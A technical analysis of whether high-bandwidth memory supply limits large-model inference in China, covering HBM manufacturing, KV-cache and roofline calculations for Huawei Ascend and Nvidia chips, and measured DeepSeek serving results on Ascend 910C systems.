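# High-bandwidth memory supply as the limit on Chinese large-model inference

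## High-bandwidth memory and how a language model uses it

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a vertical stack of memory chips that sits right beside a processor. Nearly all processors for large AI models rely on it because these models move a great deal of data for every word they produce. The South Korean firm SK Hynix made the first HBM chip in December 2013, after developing the idea with the American processor designer AMD. AMD first used it in 2015, in a graphics chip for video games, and Nvidia announced a data-centre processor with HBM a year later. By early 2026, HBM accounted for half of the production cost of an AI chip, according to *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026).

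Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has mostly used high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from Samsung and SK Hynix. In December 2024 the United States restricted the sale of HBM to China, when Chinese memory makers had barely begun to produce their own. Epoch AI, a research organisation, calls HBM the binding constraint on Huawei's chip production in the near term. A broader claim based on that judgement is that HBM limits large-model inference in China, where inference means running a trained model to answer users.

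### How a stack is built

Memory starts out as a wafer, a disc of silicon on which a factory prints many copies of one circuit before cutting it into separate rectangles, or dies. The dies in HBM hold DRAM, the same kind of memory that a laptop uses for its running programs, but the manufacturer assembles them differently. It etches fine vertical holes through the dies and fills them with metal to form through-silicon vias, which carry power and signals between layers. It then grinds the wafers thin and bonds 8 to 16 memory dies on top of a base die, which handles the traffic between the stack and the processor. Finally, a packaging firm mounts several stacks and the processor side by side on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. People normally call the finished package an "AI chip".

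HBM is fast because it has many data wires. A module of DDR5, the current standard server memory, has 64, which deliver about 51 gigabytes per second when each runs at 6.4 gigabits per second. An HBM3 stack can run its wires at the same speed but has 1,024 of them, so it delivers about 819 gigabytes per second. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) explain in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that HBM needs an interposer because neither a circuit board nor an ordinary package base has room for wiring this dense. HBM also has to sit directly against the edge of the processor to reduce delay and energy use. Only two of the processor's four edges are free for memory, so adding capacity means building taller stacks.

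All this makes HBM harder to manufacture than ordinary memory. The vias take up room. Patel and colleagues give a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre for SK Hynix's HBM3 dies and 0.296 for one of its ordinary DDR4 dies, so a wafer of HBM stores little more than half as much. Converting an ordinary memory line to HBM also requires extra machines for the vias, and these machines are the main bottleneck in conversion.

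Yield is the share of dies, stacks or packaged chips that meet specification. One bad bond can ruin a whole stack, so losses compound with each bonding step. Patel and colleagues use a simple model in which the yield of a stack is the yield of one bonding step raised to the power of the number of steps. If 99% of bonds succeed, about 92% of stacks with eight memory dies survive, and about 89% of those with twelve. If only 95% succeed, the figures are 66% and 54%. Real stacks do somewhat worse, since small misalignments that are harmless in a low stack add up in a tall one. A newcomer therefore loses output on the wafer, in the stack, and when the packaging firm joins the stacks to a processor. A reported yield could refer to any of these stages, so it is hard to interpret unless the stage is specified.

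The industry counts HBM in generations. A terabyte per second (TB/s) is a thousand gigabytes per second.

| Generation | Bandwidth per stack | Capacity per stack |
|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | about 0.4 TB/s | 16 GB |
| HBM3 | about 0.8 TB/s | 16 to 24 GB |
| HBM3E | about 1 TB/s | 24 to 36 GB |
| HBM4 | up to 2 TB/s | up to 64 GB |

Only the HBM4 row gives the limits set by a standard, which JEDEC, the industry's standards body, published in 2025. That standard doubles the number of data wires to 2,048. The HBM2E and HBM3E rows describe typical stacks in use. For example, Huawei's Ascend 910C gets 3.2 TB/s of bandwidth and 128 GB of capacity from eight HBM2E stacks. The HBM3 bandwidth comes from the wire calculation above and is a little lower than the figure in James (2025), which is rounded to half of HBM4's bandwidth.

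SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States together control 97% of the world's HBM wafer production, according to Grunewald and Akula. CXMT, the leading Chinese maker, was still on second-generation HBM in early 2026.

### Prefill and decode

A large language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers set during training. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a user sends a prompt, the chip first processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, a phase called prefill. The chip uses each weight it reads from memory for many tokens, so it does many calculations per byte read (high arithmetic intensity). Its calculating speed therefore limits how fast prefill runs.

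Unlike the prompt, the answer has to be generated one token at a time, in a phase called decode, because each new token depends on the ones before it. For each token, the chip has to read the weights from memory again. When it serves a single user, it does very little computation with each weight, so its arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data. Patel and Singh (2026), in their survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, accordingly class prefill as limited by computation and decode as limited by memory.

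Decode also needs a record of the conversation so far. For every earlier token the model computes a set of intermediate results, called keys and values, which it consults when choosing the next token. To avoid computing them afresh each time, the chip stores them in the key-value cache, or KV cache. Patel and Singh give its size, with numbers stored at 16 bits, as

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2 bytes,

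where the first 2 stands for one key and one value, and the last for the two bytes that each number occupies. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each. That makes about 0.33 megabytes per token. A conversation of 4,000 tokens takes up 1.3 GB, and one of 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, takes up 43 GB. The weights themselves need 140 GB.

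A model's weights and its cache have to fit into memory together. Two Nvidia H100 chips have 160 GB between them, and the weights of Llama 3 70B leave 20 GB of that free. This is enough to hold the cache for about fifteen conversations of 4,000 tokens, or for less than half of one conversation of 128,000. The Chinese firm DeepSeek compresses keys and values together, which by Patel and Singh's account cuts the cache roughly tenfold relative to the original design. Many recent models also use only a fraction of their weights for any one token (the "mixture-of-experts" design). This reduces calculation and, for a single user, the amount of data read from memory, but all of the weights still have to be in memory because the next token may use different ones.

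Memory capacity determines which models fit on a chip, how long conversations can be and how many of them the chip can keep open, while memory bandwidth determines how fast the chip can read what it holds. Capacity also limits the batch, the group of requests that a chip serves in the same decode step. The chip can read the weights once for the whole batch, so a larger batch lowers the cost of each token. But each request needs its own KV cache, so the batch can grow only until memory is full.

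Batching also changes which parts of decode are limited by memory. With a large enough batch, the parts of the model that use only weights become limited by calculation, as prefill is. The part that reads the KV cache does not, because conversations share only the cache for a common opening. Patel and Singh hold that this part remains limited by bandwidth at any batch size. Decode is therefore much more firmly limited by memory for long conversations than for short ones served in large batches.

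Caches in active use stay in HBM, but operators already move the caches of idle conversations to ordinary server memory or solid-state drives and fetch them back when the user returns.

### The chips in question

Huawei sells its AI chips under the name Ascend. The 910B is the second generation of the Ascend 910. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says it is made in mainland China, apparently by SMIC, the country's most advanced chip manufacturer. The 910C joins two 910Bs in one package, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). The newer 950PR and 950DT share a processor die but have different memory. In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Huawei executive Xu announced that the company intends the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode and training. These chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which has been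 on sale since 2022. Nvidia's B300 belongs to the later Blackwell generation.

| Chip | Memory type | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | HBM2E | 64 GB | about 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | HBM2E | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | HiBL 1.0, probably close to LPDDR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | HiZQ 2.0, a form of HBM | 96 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT, larger version | HiZQ 2.0, a form of HBM | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
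| Nvidia H100 | HBM3 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s |
| Nvidia B300 | HBM3E | 288 GB | 8 TB/s |

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined* gives the 910C's bandwidth, and the 910B's is half that. Lockwood, an engineer who compiles chip specifications, drew on Huawei's technical white paper for the 950 series. The white paper also lists a slower 950PR with 112 GB of memory at 1.4 TB/s.

Xu mentioned only the 144 GB version of the 950DT in his speech. Huawei specifies the 96 GB version for its eight-chip Atlas 650E server and also uses it in its 64-chip Atlas 950 SuperPoD cabinet. Epoch AI infers that both versions have four stacks, with eight memory dies per stack in the smaller version and probably twelve in the larger. That would explain why they have the same bandwidth, since adding dies to a stack lets it hold more data but doesn't add wires to the processor.

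The 950PR's memory is harder to classify. Xu called it a low-cost HBM. Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the cheaper and slower memory found in phones, partly because a purported picture of the chip shows the memory modules too far from the processor for HBM. The picture is weak evidence by itself, but the chip's low bandwidth is also consistent with LPDDR. The 950PR has as much memory as the 910C but reads it at half the speed.

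The 910C needs eight stacks and the 950DT needs four faster ones, so converting a number of stacks into a number of chips requires knowing the generation of the memory and the chip it will go into. The B300 outperforms the 950DT almost seven to one in 4-bit arithmetic, by Epoch AI's figures, but only two to one in memory bandwidth. The bandwidth ratio is often more informative for decode.

### The claim as a chain

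The argument that HBM limits large-model inference in China has four links.

1. Decode depends on memory. Bandwidth and capacity, more than calculating speed, determine how many tokens a chip can generate and for how many users.
2. No substitute does the job as well. China makes LPDDR in volume, but a chip that uses it gives up much of its bandwidth.
3. The United States has cut off the foreign supply, and the Chinese stock is running down. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks before the controls took effect, and expects that stock to run out in 2026.
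4. Domestic supply is too small. Of the 1.5 million or so Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, Chinese HBM would suffice for about 240,000.

The conclusion that HBM is the binding constraint means that a little more HBM would raise output, while more of the other inputs would not. If a factory has 1,000 processors and 4,000 memory stacks, and each finished chip takes one processor and eight stacks, it can complete 500 chips. Eight more stacks would give it one more chip, while another hundred processors would go unused. Once the factory has more than 8,000 stacks, processors become the binding constraint, although each chip still needs eight stacks.

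The example also shows that the conclusion could be false even if all four links hold. HBM may be scarce and indispensable, but something else may be scarcer, such as processor dies from SMIC or the capacity to package them. Epoch AI assumes that HBM limits Huawei's production through 2028, and notes that its estimates of domestic output would be upper bounds if processors or packaging ran short first.

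Chinese companies can also serve models on Nvidia hardware, so their capacity doesn't depend only on chips made in China. HBM built into a finished processor falls under different rules from loose stacks. Grunewald and Akula report that the Trump administration decided to let China buy the H200, an Nvidia chip with considerably more memory bandwidth than the Chinese alternatives of the time. Importing these chips increases the memory available for inference in China but not Huawei's supply of HBM.

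Calculations and hardware tests help show whether decode depends on memory and whether a substitute would work. Legal texts, teardowns and trade records provide evidence about foreign supply and the stock, while production reports and supply models provide evidence about domestic output. Chip designs, prices and service limits are indirect evidence about the whole chain.

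## What calculation shows: how memory sets the rate of token generation

To generate a token, a chip has to fetch numbers from memory and calculate with them. It can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. The published specifications of a model and a chip are enough to calculate both times. The results bear on the first two links of the chain, which are whether decode depends on memory and what a chip loses when slower memory replaces HBM. The calculated speeds are upper limits, since real systems fall short of a chip's rated speed.

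### The roofline

Engineers compare the two times with the roofline model, which Williams and colleagues published in 2009. It rests on arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a program does per byte it reads from memory. *GQLA* (2026), a paper on fitting a model's attention mechanism to different chips, uses the model in this form:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak calculating speed) and (arithmetic intensity × bandwidth)

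On a graph, attainable speed rises in a straight line with intensity and then goes flat, like the outline of a roof. The intensity at the corner, called the ridge point, equals peak calculating speed divided by bandwidth. Below the ridge point, faster memory speeds up the program but faster arithmetic doesn't, and above it the reverse is true.

An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and reads 3.35 TB/s, so its ridge point is about 295 operations per byte. TrendForce puts the Ascend 910C at about 800 trillion operations per second, which gives it a ridge point of about 250. Ridge points have tended to rise because computing speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. According to *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025), every two years computing speed has roughly tripled, while HBM bandwidth has grown about 1.6-fold.

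Decode for a single user falls far below these ridge points. Each two-byte weight is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does about one operation per byte. For Llama 3 70B on two 910Cs, one token needs about 140 billion operations, which the pair could finish in 0.09 milliseconds, but reading the 140 GB of weights takes 22 milliseconds. The arithmetic units could do 250 times as much work in those 22 milliseconds.

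In prefill the chip uses each weight for every token of the prompt, so with 16-bit weights the intensity roughly equals the number of tokens. A 910C therefore passes its ridge point when the prompt is longer than about 250 tokens. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the same pair needs about 0.7 seconds for the arithmetic but still only 22 milliseconds to read the weights.

This explains why Huawei can sell one processor die with two kinds of memory. Both versions of the Ascend 950 do a quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, but their memory speeds differ, so the ridge point is 250 for the 950DT and 625 for the 950PR. With 8-bit weights, the intensity of prefill is about twice the number of tokens, so any prompt longer than about 310 tokens keeps the 950PR's arithmetic units busy. Its slower memory therefore has little effect on prefill speed but greatly slows decode.

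### Two formulas

If reading sets the pace of decode, then the time for a step depends on how many bytes the chip has to read: the weights once for the whole batch, plus each conversation's KV cache. Tejinder Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, adds up this traffic for a standard model, and dividing it by the bandwidth gives the first formula:

time per decode step ≥ (weight bytes read + batch × context length × cache bytes per token) ÷ bandwidth

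Context length here means the number of tokens in a conversation so far. Each step produces one token for every conversation in the batch, so the total number of tokens generated per second is the batch size divided by the time per step in seconds.

The second formula limits the batch:

largest batch = (capacity − weights) ÷ (context length × cache bytes per token)

The result has to be rounded down to a whole number of conversations. *FlashAccel* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Qwen3-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up about 64 GB of an H100's 80 GB, leaving about 16 GB for conversations. Each conversation of 8,000 tokens needs about 2 GB, so the chip can serve at most eight at once. Larger batches would raise its output considerably and slow each user only slightly, but they don't fit in memory.

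Capacity in this formula means memory that the chip can read at full speed. A server also has plenty of ordinary memory, but the usual connection to it carries about 64 GB per second, around a fiftieth of an H100's memory bandwidth. A 42 GB cache would take two thirds of a second to cross that connection, and would have to cross it again for every token.

The two formulas can be combined. When memory is full, the chip reads nearly all of it in every step, so a step takes about as long as capacity divided by bandwidth. That is 40 milliseconds for a 910C, 80 for a 950PR and 36 for the larger 950DT. It follows that

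total tokens per second ≈ bandwidth ÷ (context length × cache bytes per token) × (1 − weights ÷ capacity)

Doubling bandwidth doubles output. Capacity affects output only by changing the share of memory left free by the weights. For Llama 3 70B, going from 256 GB to 512 GB raises that share from 45% to 73% and output by about 60%. Each further doubling adds less. A system with less than 140 GB can't run the model in this form, however fast its memory is.

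### Llama 3 70B on pairs of chips

Llama 3 70B uses 0.33 MB of cache per token, so a conversation of 128,000 tokens takes up 42 GB and one of 8,000 takes up 2.6 GB. ("128K" often means 131,072 tokens, which take up 43 GB.) The table applies the formulas to pairs of chips, with each pair holding as many conversations as it can, and gives the total rate for each pair.

| Pair of chips | Capacity | Bandwidth | Conversations of 128,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Conversations of 8,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
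|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C | 256 GB | 6.4 TB/s | 2 | 57 | 44 | 1,100 |
| Ascend 950PR | 256 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 2 | 29 | 44 | 550 |
| Ascend 950DT, smaller version | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | 1 | 44 | 19 | 800 |
| Ascend 950DT, larger version | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 3 | 90 | 56 | 1,560 |
| Nvidia H100 | 160 GB | 6.7 TB/s | 0 | none | 7 | 300 |

In the first row, two 910Cs have 116 GB left after loading the weights, enough for two long conversations but not a third. Each step reads 140 GB of weights and 84 GB of cache. Reading this 224 GB at 6.4 TB/s takes 35 milliseconds, so the chips complete 28.6 steps per second, each producing one token for each conversation. The method can be checked against Singh's figure of 44 tokens per second for one 128,000-token conversation on a single Nvidia B200, which has the same capacity and bandwidth as two of the smaller 950DTs.

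The 950PRs can hold as many conversations in memory as the 910Cs, but they have half the bandwidth and so generate tokens half as fast. The slower version of the 950PR, which Huawei sells in its Atlas 350 card, would generate 25 tokens per second with long conversations and 400 with short ones.

The comparison still understates the 950PR's disadvantage, because it ignores how long each user waits. With 44 conversations of 8,000 tokens, each user gets 25 tokens per second from the 910Cs and 12.5 from the 950PRs. If the operator promises at least 20, the 910Cs can still serve all 44 conversations, but the 950PRs have to finish each step within 50 milliseconds, in which they can read 160 GB. The weights take up 140 GB of this, which leaves room for seven conversations and a total of about 140 tokens per second. With half the bandwidth, the 950PRs now produce about an eighth of the output, because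 reading the weights takes up most of each step.

The two versions of the 950DT show the effect of capacity alone. They have the same memory bandwidth, but the larger one holds three long conversations instead of one and generates twice as many tokens. The smaller version generates fewer tokens in total than the 910C, despite having 25% more bandwidth. But it serves its one conversation faster, at 44 tokens per second compared with 29 for each user of the 910Cs. An operator could reasonably prefer either the smaller 950DT or the 910C, depending on whether speed for each user or total output matters more.

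Shortening conversations from 128,000 tokens to 8,000 makes each cache 16 times smaller and raises the 910C pair's output 19-fold. The increase is more than 16-fold because the number of conversations is rounded down to a whole number, and two long conversations leave much of the free memory empty. A figure for tokens per second therefore means little without a context length.

Serving this model on pairs of chips is also inefficient, because the weights fill more than half of each pair's memory. Eight pooled 910Cs need only one copy of the weights. They can hold 337 conversations of 8,000 tokens and generate up to about 8,400 tokens per second, or 1,050 per chip, compared with 550 per chip in a pair. Operators can therefore generate more tokens per second from a fixed number of memory stacks by pooling chips, if the network between the chips is fast enough.

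### When the cache outweighs the weights

With few or short conversations, most of the traffic consists of weights. As conversations grow, the caches overtake them. The two are equal when

context length = weight bytes ÷ (batch × cache bytes per token)

For Llama 3 70B, cache traffic equals weight traffic when each conversation reaches 427,000 tokens divided by the batch size. A single conversation would have to reach 427,000 tokens, more than three times the model's limit. The crossover comes at about 13,400 tokens per conversation for a batch of 32, and about 1,700 for a batch of 256. Singh concludes that in long-context serving at scale, caches nearly always account for more memory traffic than weights.

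That conclusion assumes a system large enough to hold the batch. At the crossover, the caches take up as many bytes as the weights, so a system that reads everything once per step needs room for both, or 280 GB in this case. Two 910Cs have only 256 GB and can't reach the crossover, while two 950DTs, which have more memory, barely can. In the pool of eight 910Cs, caches can make up 86% of the memory traffic.

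Older designs cross over much sooner because their attention heads don't share keys and values. *PackKV* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a conversation of 100,000 tokens with Code Llama 7B, a small Meta model for programming, needs 50 GB of cache against 14 GB of weights. By those figures, the cache for a single conversation grows as large as the weights at about 28,000 tokens. In the paper's profiling at 100,000 tokens, the processor spent 94% of its time multiplying matrices by single vectors, an operation in which a chip uses each number it reads only once.

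Shrinking the cache saves little bandwidth below the crossover. Singh calculates that storing the cache at 2 bits per number instead of 16 would make decode only 1.25 times faster for one conversation of 128,000 tokens, but 4.8 times faster for a batch of 32.

### The large-batch objection

Commercial services run batches much larger than one or two conversations. With 16-bit weights, the intensity of the weight layers equals the batch size, so on a 910C these layers reach the ridge point at about 250 conversations. Beyond that, more bandwidth wouldn't speed them up. If this were true of the whole model, a shortage of fast memory would matter much less to large services than the single-user calculation suggests.

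*PAPI* (2025) plots the weight layers of the 30-billion-weight model OPT-30B on the roofline of an Nvidia A100 and finds that they become limited by calculation when the batch exceeds 32. The threshold is low because each conversation in this test submits eight guessed tokens per step for the model to check. A batch of 32 therefore uses every weight 256 times per step, which is above the A100's ridge point of about 160.

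Attention over the cache does the same number of operations per byte at any batch size, since each added conversation brings its own cache. In Llama 3 70B the number is about eight, because eight attention heads share each stored key and value. *Mind the Memory Gap* (2025) found the same pattern on real hardware in several models without this sharing, where attention did between 0.5 and 1 operation per byte at every batch size. At the largest batches, attention used all the available memory bandwidth, and total output stopped growing.

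The combined intensity of weight layers and attention has an upper limit, however large the batch. Singh shows that at 128,000 tokens, the intensity of a whole decode step for Llama 3 70B lies between 8 and 11.3 operations per byte once the batch is eight or more. The 910C's ridge point is 250. At 8,000 tokens the limit is about 61. A large enough batch could bring the whole step to the ridge point only in conversations shorter than about 1,800 tokens. So the objection holds for short questions and answers, but not for long documents or for agents, which accumulate long histories.

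Memory capacity weakens the objection further. A large batch lets an operator escape the bandwidth limit on the weight layers, but its cache takes up a lot of memory. For Llama 3 70B, 250 conversations of 8,000 tokens need about 655 GB of cache in addition to the weights. Holding both takes seven 910Cs.

The result depends on the chip. Nvidia's H20-3e, an export-restricted model, has more bandwidth than the earlier H800 but only about a seventh of its calculating speed. *GQLA* puts the H20-3e's ridge point at about 31, compared with 295 for the H800. On this chip, the weight layers of Llama 3 70B become limited by calculation at a batch size of about 31. According to the paper, an attention design tuned for the H800 would leave part of the H20-3e's memory bandwidth unused. More HBM would help a service running on these chips less than one running on Ascends.

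### A current Chinese model

Llama 3 70B is convenient because its design is simple, but Chinese developers have since built models that need far less cache, such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek released an updated version on 17 October 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* (2026). The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters, of which 16 billion are active for each generated token. The model can handle contexts of up to a million tokens.

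The model's main cache takes up 890 bytes per token, 1/368 as much as Llama 3 70B's. This follows from the published dimensions. Each cache entry consists of 512 4-bit numbers, which occupy 288 bytes with their scaling factors. A 68-byte index key, which helps the model find relevant entries, brings the total to 356 bytes. Four of the 40 layers store such entries, and most of the others reuse them. Three of the four store one entry for every two tokens, and the fourth stores one for every token. Together they store 2.5 entries per token, which take up 356 × 2.5 = 890 bytes. Every layer also keeps a separate cache of the latest 128 tokens, which adds about 3 MB per conversation regardless of length.

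A conversation of 128,000 tokens needs about 117 MB of memory, compared with 42 GB for Llama 3 70B. If DeepSeek stores most of the weights at 4 bits, as it does in the V4 models, they take up about 300 GB, which is more than two chips can hold. A further 196 billion parameters sit in lookup tables, which the system can fetch from ordinary server memory in advance. Four of the larger 950DTs have 576 GB in total and could hold about 2,350 conversations of this length alongside the weights. Four 950PRs could hold about 1,800.

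The first formula needs two adjustments for this model, one of which concerns the weights. For a single user, the chips read only the active experts and the parts that every token uses, about 12 GB. But different tokens use different experts, 6 of the 384 in each layer. If tokens are assigned to experts evenly and independently, a batch of 44 uses half the experts in a layer and a batch of 256 uses 98%. A busy service therefore reads nearly all 300 GB of weights in every step, so the mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic it does but hardly reduces the bandwidth it needs.

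The other adjustment is to cache traffic, because the model reads only part of what it stores. At each step it scans the index keys, picks the 512 most relevant entries for each layer and reads only those. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, this comes to about 35 MB per step based on the published dimensions, less than a third of the memory the conversation occupies. At this length, cache traffic would match weight traffic only at a batch size of about 8,600, several times what the four chips can hold, so in this model the weights account for most of the traffic even with long conversations.

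With 256 conversations of 128,000 tokens each, a decoding step on the four 950DTs takes at least 19 milliseconds for reading memory and only 2 or 3 for arithmetic, which limits output to about 13,500 tokens per second. Four 950PRs, which have the same processor dies, would take 47 milliseconds to read memory and reach about 5,400 tokens per second. Decoding speed therefore depends on bandwidth here. Capacity no longer matters, because four of the smaller 950DTs could hold more than 700 such conversations and would be just as fast as the larger ones.

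But if the operator fills the memory with 2,350 conversations, the 950DTs need about 24 milliseconds for reading and over 20 for arithmetic, so neither clearly limits the step. Bandwidth still limits the experts, because each one processes only a sixty-fourth of the batch on average. They would need a batch of roughly 4,000 to reach the ridge point, while the parts that every token uses reach it at a much smaller batch size. On the 950PRs, reading still takes about three times as long as arithmetic, even with memory full.

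DeepSeek's design also weakens the rule that attention is always limited by bandwidth. All 64 attention heads in a layer share the same cache entry, which the chip uses as both key and value. Attention therefore takes about 455 operations per byte, which is above the 950DT's ridge point of 250. Scanning the index keys takes only about 120 operations per byte, which is below it. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026) concludes that in GLM-5.2, another Chinese model that reads only selected cache entries, attention in decode is limited by memory at any batch size and context length. But that analysis uses Nvidia's Rubin processor, whose ridge point is 758. The two results are compatible because a chip with less arithmetic per unit of bandwidth reaches its compute limit sooner.

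Memory capacity becomes a limit again with larger models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. The dimensions in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), together with the order of layers listed by SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, imply a cache of about 5 KB per token. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore still needs only 0.64 GB, but the weights take up about 875 GB, slightly more than six of the larger 950DTs can hold. Because the cache is compressed, most of the demand for capacity now comes from the weights rather than conversations, and an operator needs enough memory to hold the weights before serving anyone.

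### Network, software and scheduling

All these figures assume that several chips work like one chip with their combined bandwidth, but the chips have to exchange results in every layer. *DeepSeek-V4* gives a condition under which this exchange adds no time. For V4-Pro, a chip may do up to 6,144 operations per second for each byte per second of network bandwidth. An Ascend 950 has a ratio of about 500, so it meets the condition easily. But the condition assumes that the chips have enough arithmetic to do while they exchange results. With small batches they often don't, and the fixed delay of each message then adds time too. The formula's result of about 1,300 tokens per second for a single V4.1-Flash user on four 950DTs is therefore not a realistic speed.

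Where data is stored within a package can also affect how fast it is read. The B200 consists of two dies, each with half of the memory next to it. Singh calculates that a cache stored entirely beside one die can be read at only half the chip's rated bandwidth, while a cache spread over both can be read at the full rate. The 910C also joins two processors, so placement probably matters there too.

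Software affects both formulas. It takes up some memory, and because the chips can hold only whole conversations, a small loss of capacity can have a large effect. If software took a tenth of the capacity, two of the larger 950DTs would hold two conversations of 128,000 tokens instead of three, and their output would fall from 90 to about 71 tokens per second. The 910C pair's output would stay at 57. Older serving programs wasted 60% to 80% of the cache memory by reserving space in advance, whereas programs that allocate it in small blocks waste less than 4%. Speed depends just as much on the quality of the code. DeepSeek reports that overlapping communication with calculation made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than strong alternatives, in tests that covered both Nvidia and Ascend chips.

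The calculation also omits speculative decoding, which can raise the rate rather than lower it. A small helper model guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all in one step, so reading the weights once can yield more than one token. V4.1-Flash drafts five tokens at a time. The first formula limits the number of steps per second, but each step can produce an extra token for every correct guess.

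Scheduling usually lowers the totals. Requests arrive irregularly and differ in length, so the batch is rarely as full as the second formula allows. Conversations also grow while the chip is serving them, so the operator has to keep some memory free. Caches are worth keeping when users pause between messages. Wang and colleagues cite work suggesting that good reuse may take up to four times as much cache memory.

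Most of these effects apply to any chip, so the ratio between two Ascend chips running the same software is more reliable than either figure alone. A comparison between an Ascend and an Nvidia chip is less reliable because their software and networks differ.

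## What tests on real hardware show: serving on Chinese chips and with less high-bandwidth memory

Huawei engineers have published several speed tests of the Ascend 910C running DeepSeek-R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. These tests show how much of the calculated speed an operator gets in a working system, which has delays that the formulas leave out, such as chips waiting for each other. Other teams have tested ways to serve models with less HBM, on both Chinese and Nvidia hardware.

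### DeepSeek-R1 on the Ascend 910C

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on a Huawei system of 384 910C chips, connected by a fast network that lets each chip read any other's memory. The team came from Huawei and SiliconFlow, a Chinese model-hosting company. They used 256 of the chips, with six groups of 16 for prefill and one group of 160 for decode.

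The 910C has no circuits for the 8-bit floating-point numbers that DeepSeek uses, so the team converted the weights to 8-bit integers. On 16 benchmarks, no score fell more than 0.8 points below that of DeepSeek's own service. The conversion saved no memory, because most of DeepSeek's weights were already 8-bit, but 16-bit weights would have needed twice as much.

In prefill, each chip processed 5,655 tokens per second with prompts of 4,096 tokens. The figure in the paper's abstract, 6,688, is a projection that assumes the work is split perfectly evenly among the experts.

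For decode, the team set three limits on the average time per output token. A chip can meet a tighter limit only by serving fewer conversations at once. In the table, each conversation starts with 4,096 tokens in its cache. The ceilings come from the roofline calculation, using the model's published dimensions.

| Limit per token | Conversations per chip | Measured tokens per second per chip | Bandwidth ceiling | Share of ceiling |
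|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 96 | 1,943 | 8,700 | 22% |
| 30 ms | 24 | 974 | 3,300 | 29% |
| 15 ms | 8 | 538 | 1,300 | 43% |

Tightening the time limit from 50 to 15 milliseconds cut output by 72%. Shorter prompts and answers, of 1,024 tokens each, raised output to 2,733 tokens per second per chip within the 50 ms limit. Zuo and colleagues attribute the increase to smaller caches, which leave room for larger batches. But even the longer test didn't fill the memory, so the time limit probably restricted the batch before capacity did. Each of the chip's two dies had 64 GB, of which weights took up about 16 GB and caches about 14 GB.

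Huawei's cloud division got a somewhat better result. According to *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025), 144 chips each generated 2,400 tokens per second at about 50 ms per token, with prompts and answers of about 2,000 tokens.

In *FlexNPU*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the same model on all 384 chips, using 96 for prefill and 288 for decode. They required the first token within a second and each later token within 50 ms. With prompts and answers of about 1,000 tokens each, the system completed 490 requests per second, limited by prefill. The decode chips could have handled 812 requests per second, or about 2,800 tokens per second each.

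When answers grew to about 4,000 tokens, decode became the bottleneck. The system completed only 53 requests per second, or about 740 tokens per second for each decode chip. Longer caches alone don't explain the steep fall, since the cloud division reached 2,400 tokens per second per decode chip at a similar average length. A shortage of memory capacity doesn't explain it either, because the decode chips used only about 39% of their memory. Gu and colleagues then let prefill and decode share the same chips, adjusting how much time each got as the work changed. This raised throughput by 5% on one workload and 26% on the other.

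There is less evidence about the newer 950DT. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, announce an analysis of how DeepSeek-V4 runs on it, using a trace, which records when each operation starts and ends. A trace can show how well calculation and communication overlap, but it cannot replace a measurement of throughput under a latency limit.

### The gap below the bandwidth ceiling

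In the 50 ms test, each chip read about 32 GB of weights and 28 GB of cache per step. At the chip's rated bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s, that would take 19 ms, but the measured step took about 84 ms. Each step yielded 1.7 tokens per conversation because the model guessed one extra token and the team assumed 70% of the guesses would be right.

In a separate test of the attention code, Zuo and colleagues reached 84% of the chip's memory bandwidth when reading from memory was the bottleneck, close to the 90% that DeepSeek's code reached on an Nvidia H800. Most of the overall performance gap must therefore come from other work.

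In DeepSeek-R1, as in V4.1-Flash, attention heads share each cache entry. R1 has 128 heads and processes two tokens per conversation in each step, so attention does about 480 operations per byte read from memory. That is well above the 910C's ridge point, the ratio beyond which a chip is limited by its arithmetic speed rather than its memory bandwidth.

Communication takes even more time. In the cloud division's test, attention took 22% of a decode step, while sending tokens to their experts and collecting the results took about 36%. One of these two exchanges took 312 microseconds on average but sometimes almost 3,000, because every chip has to wait for the slowest.

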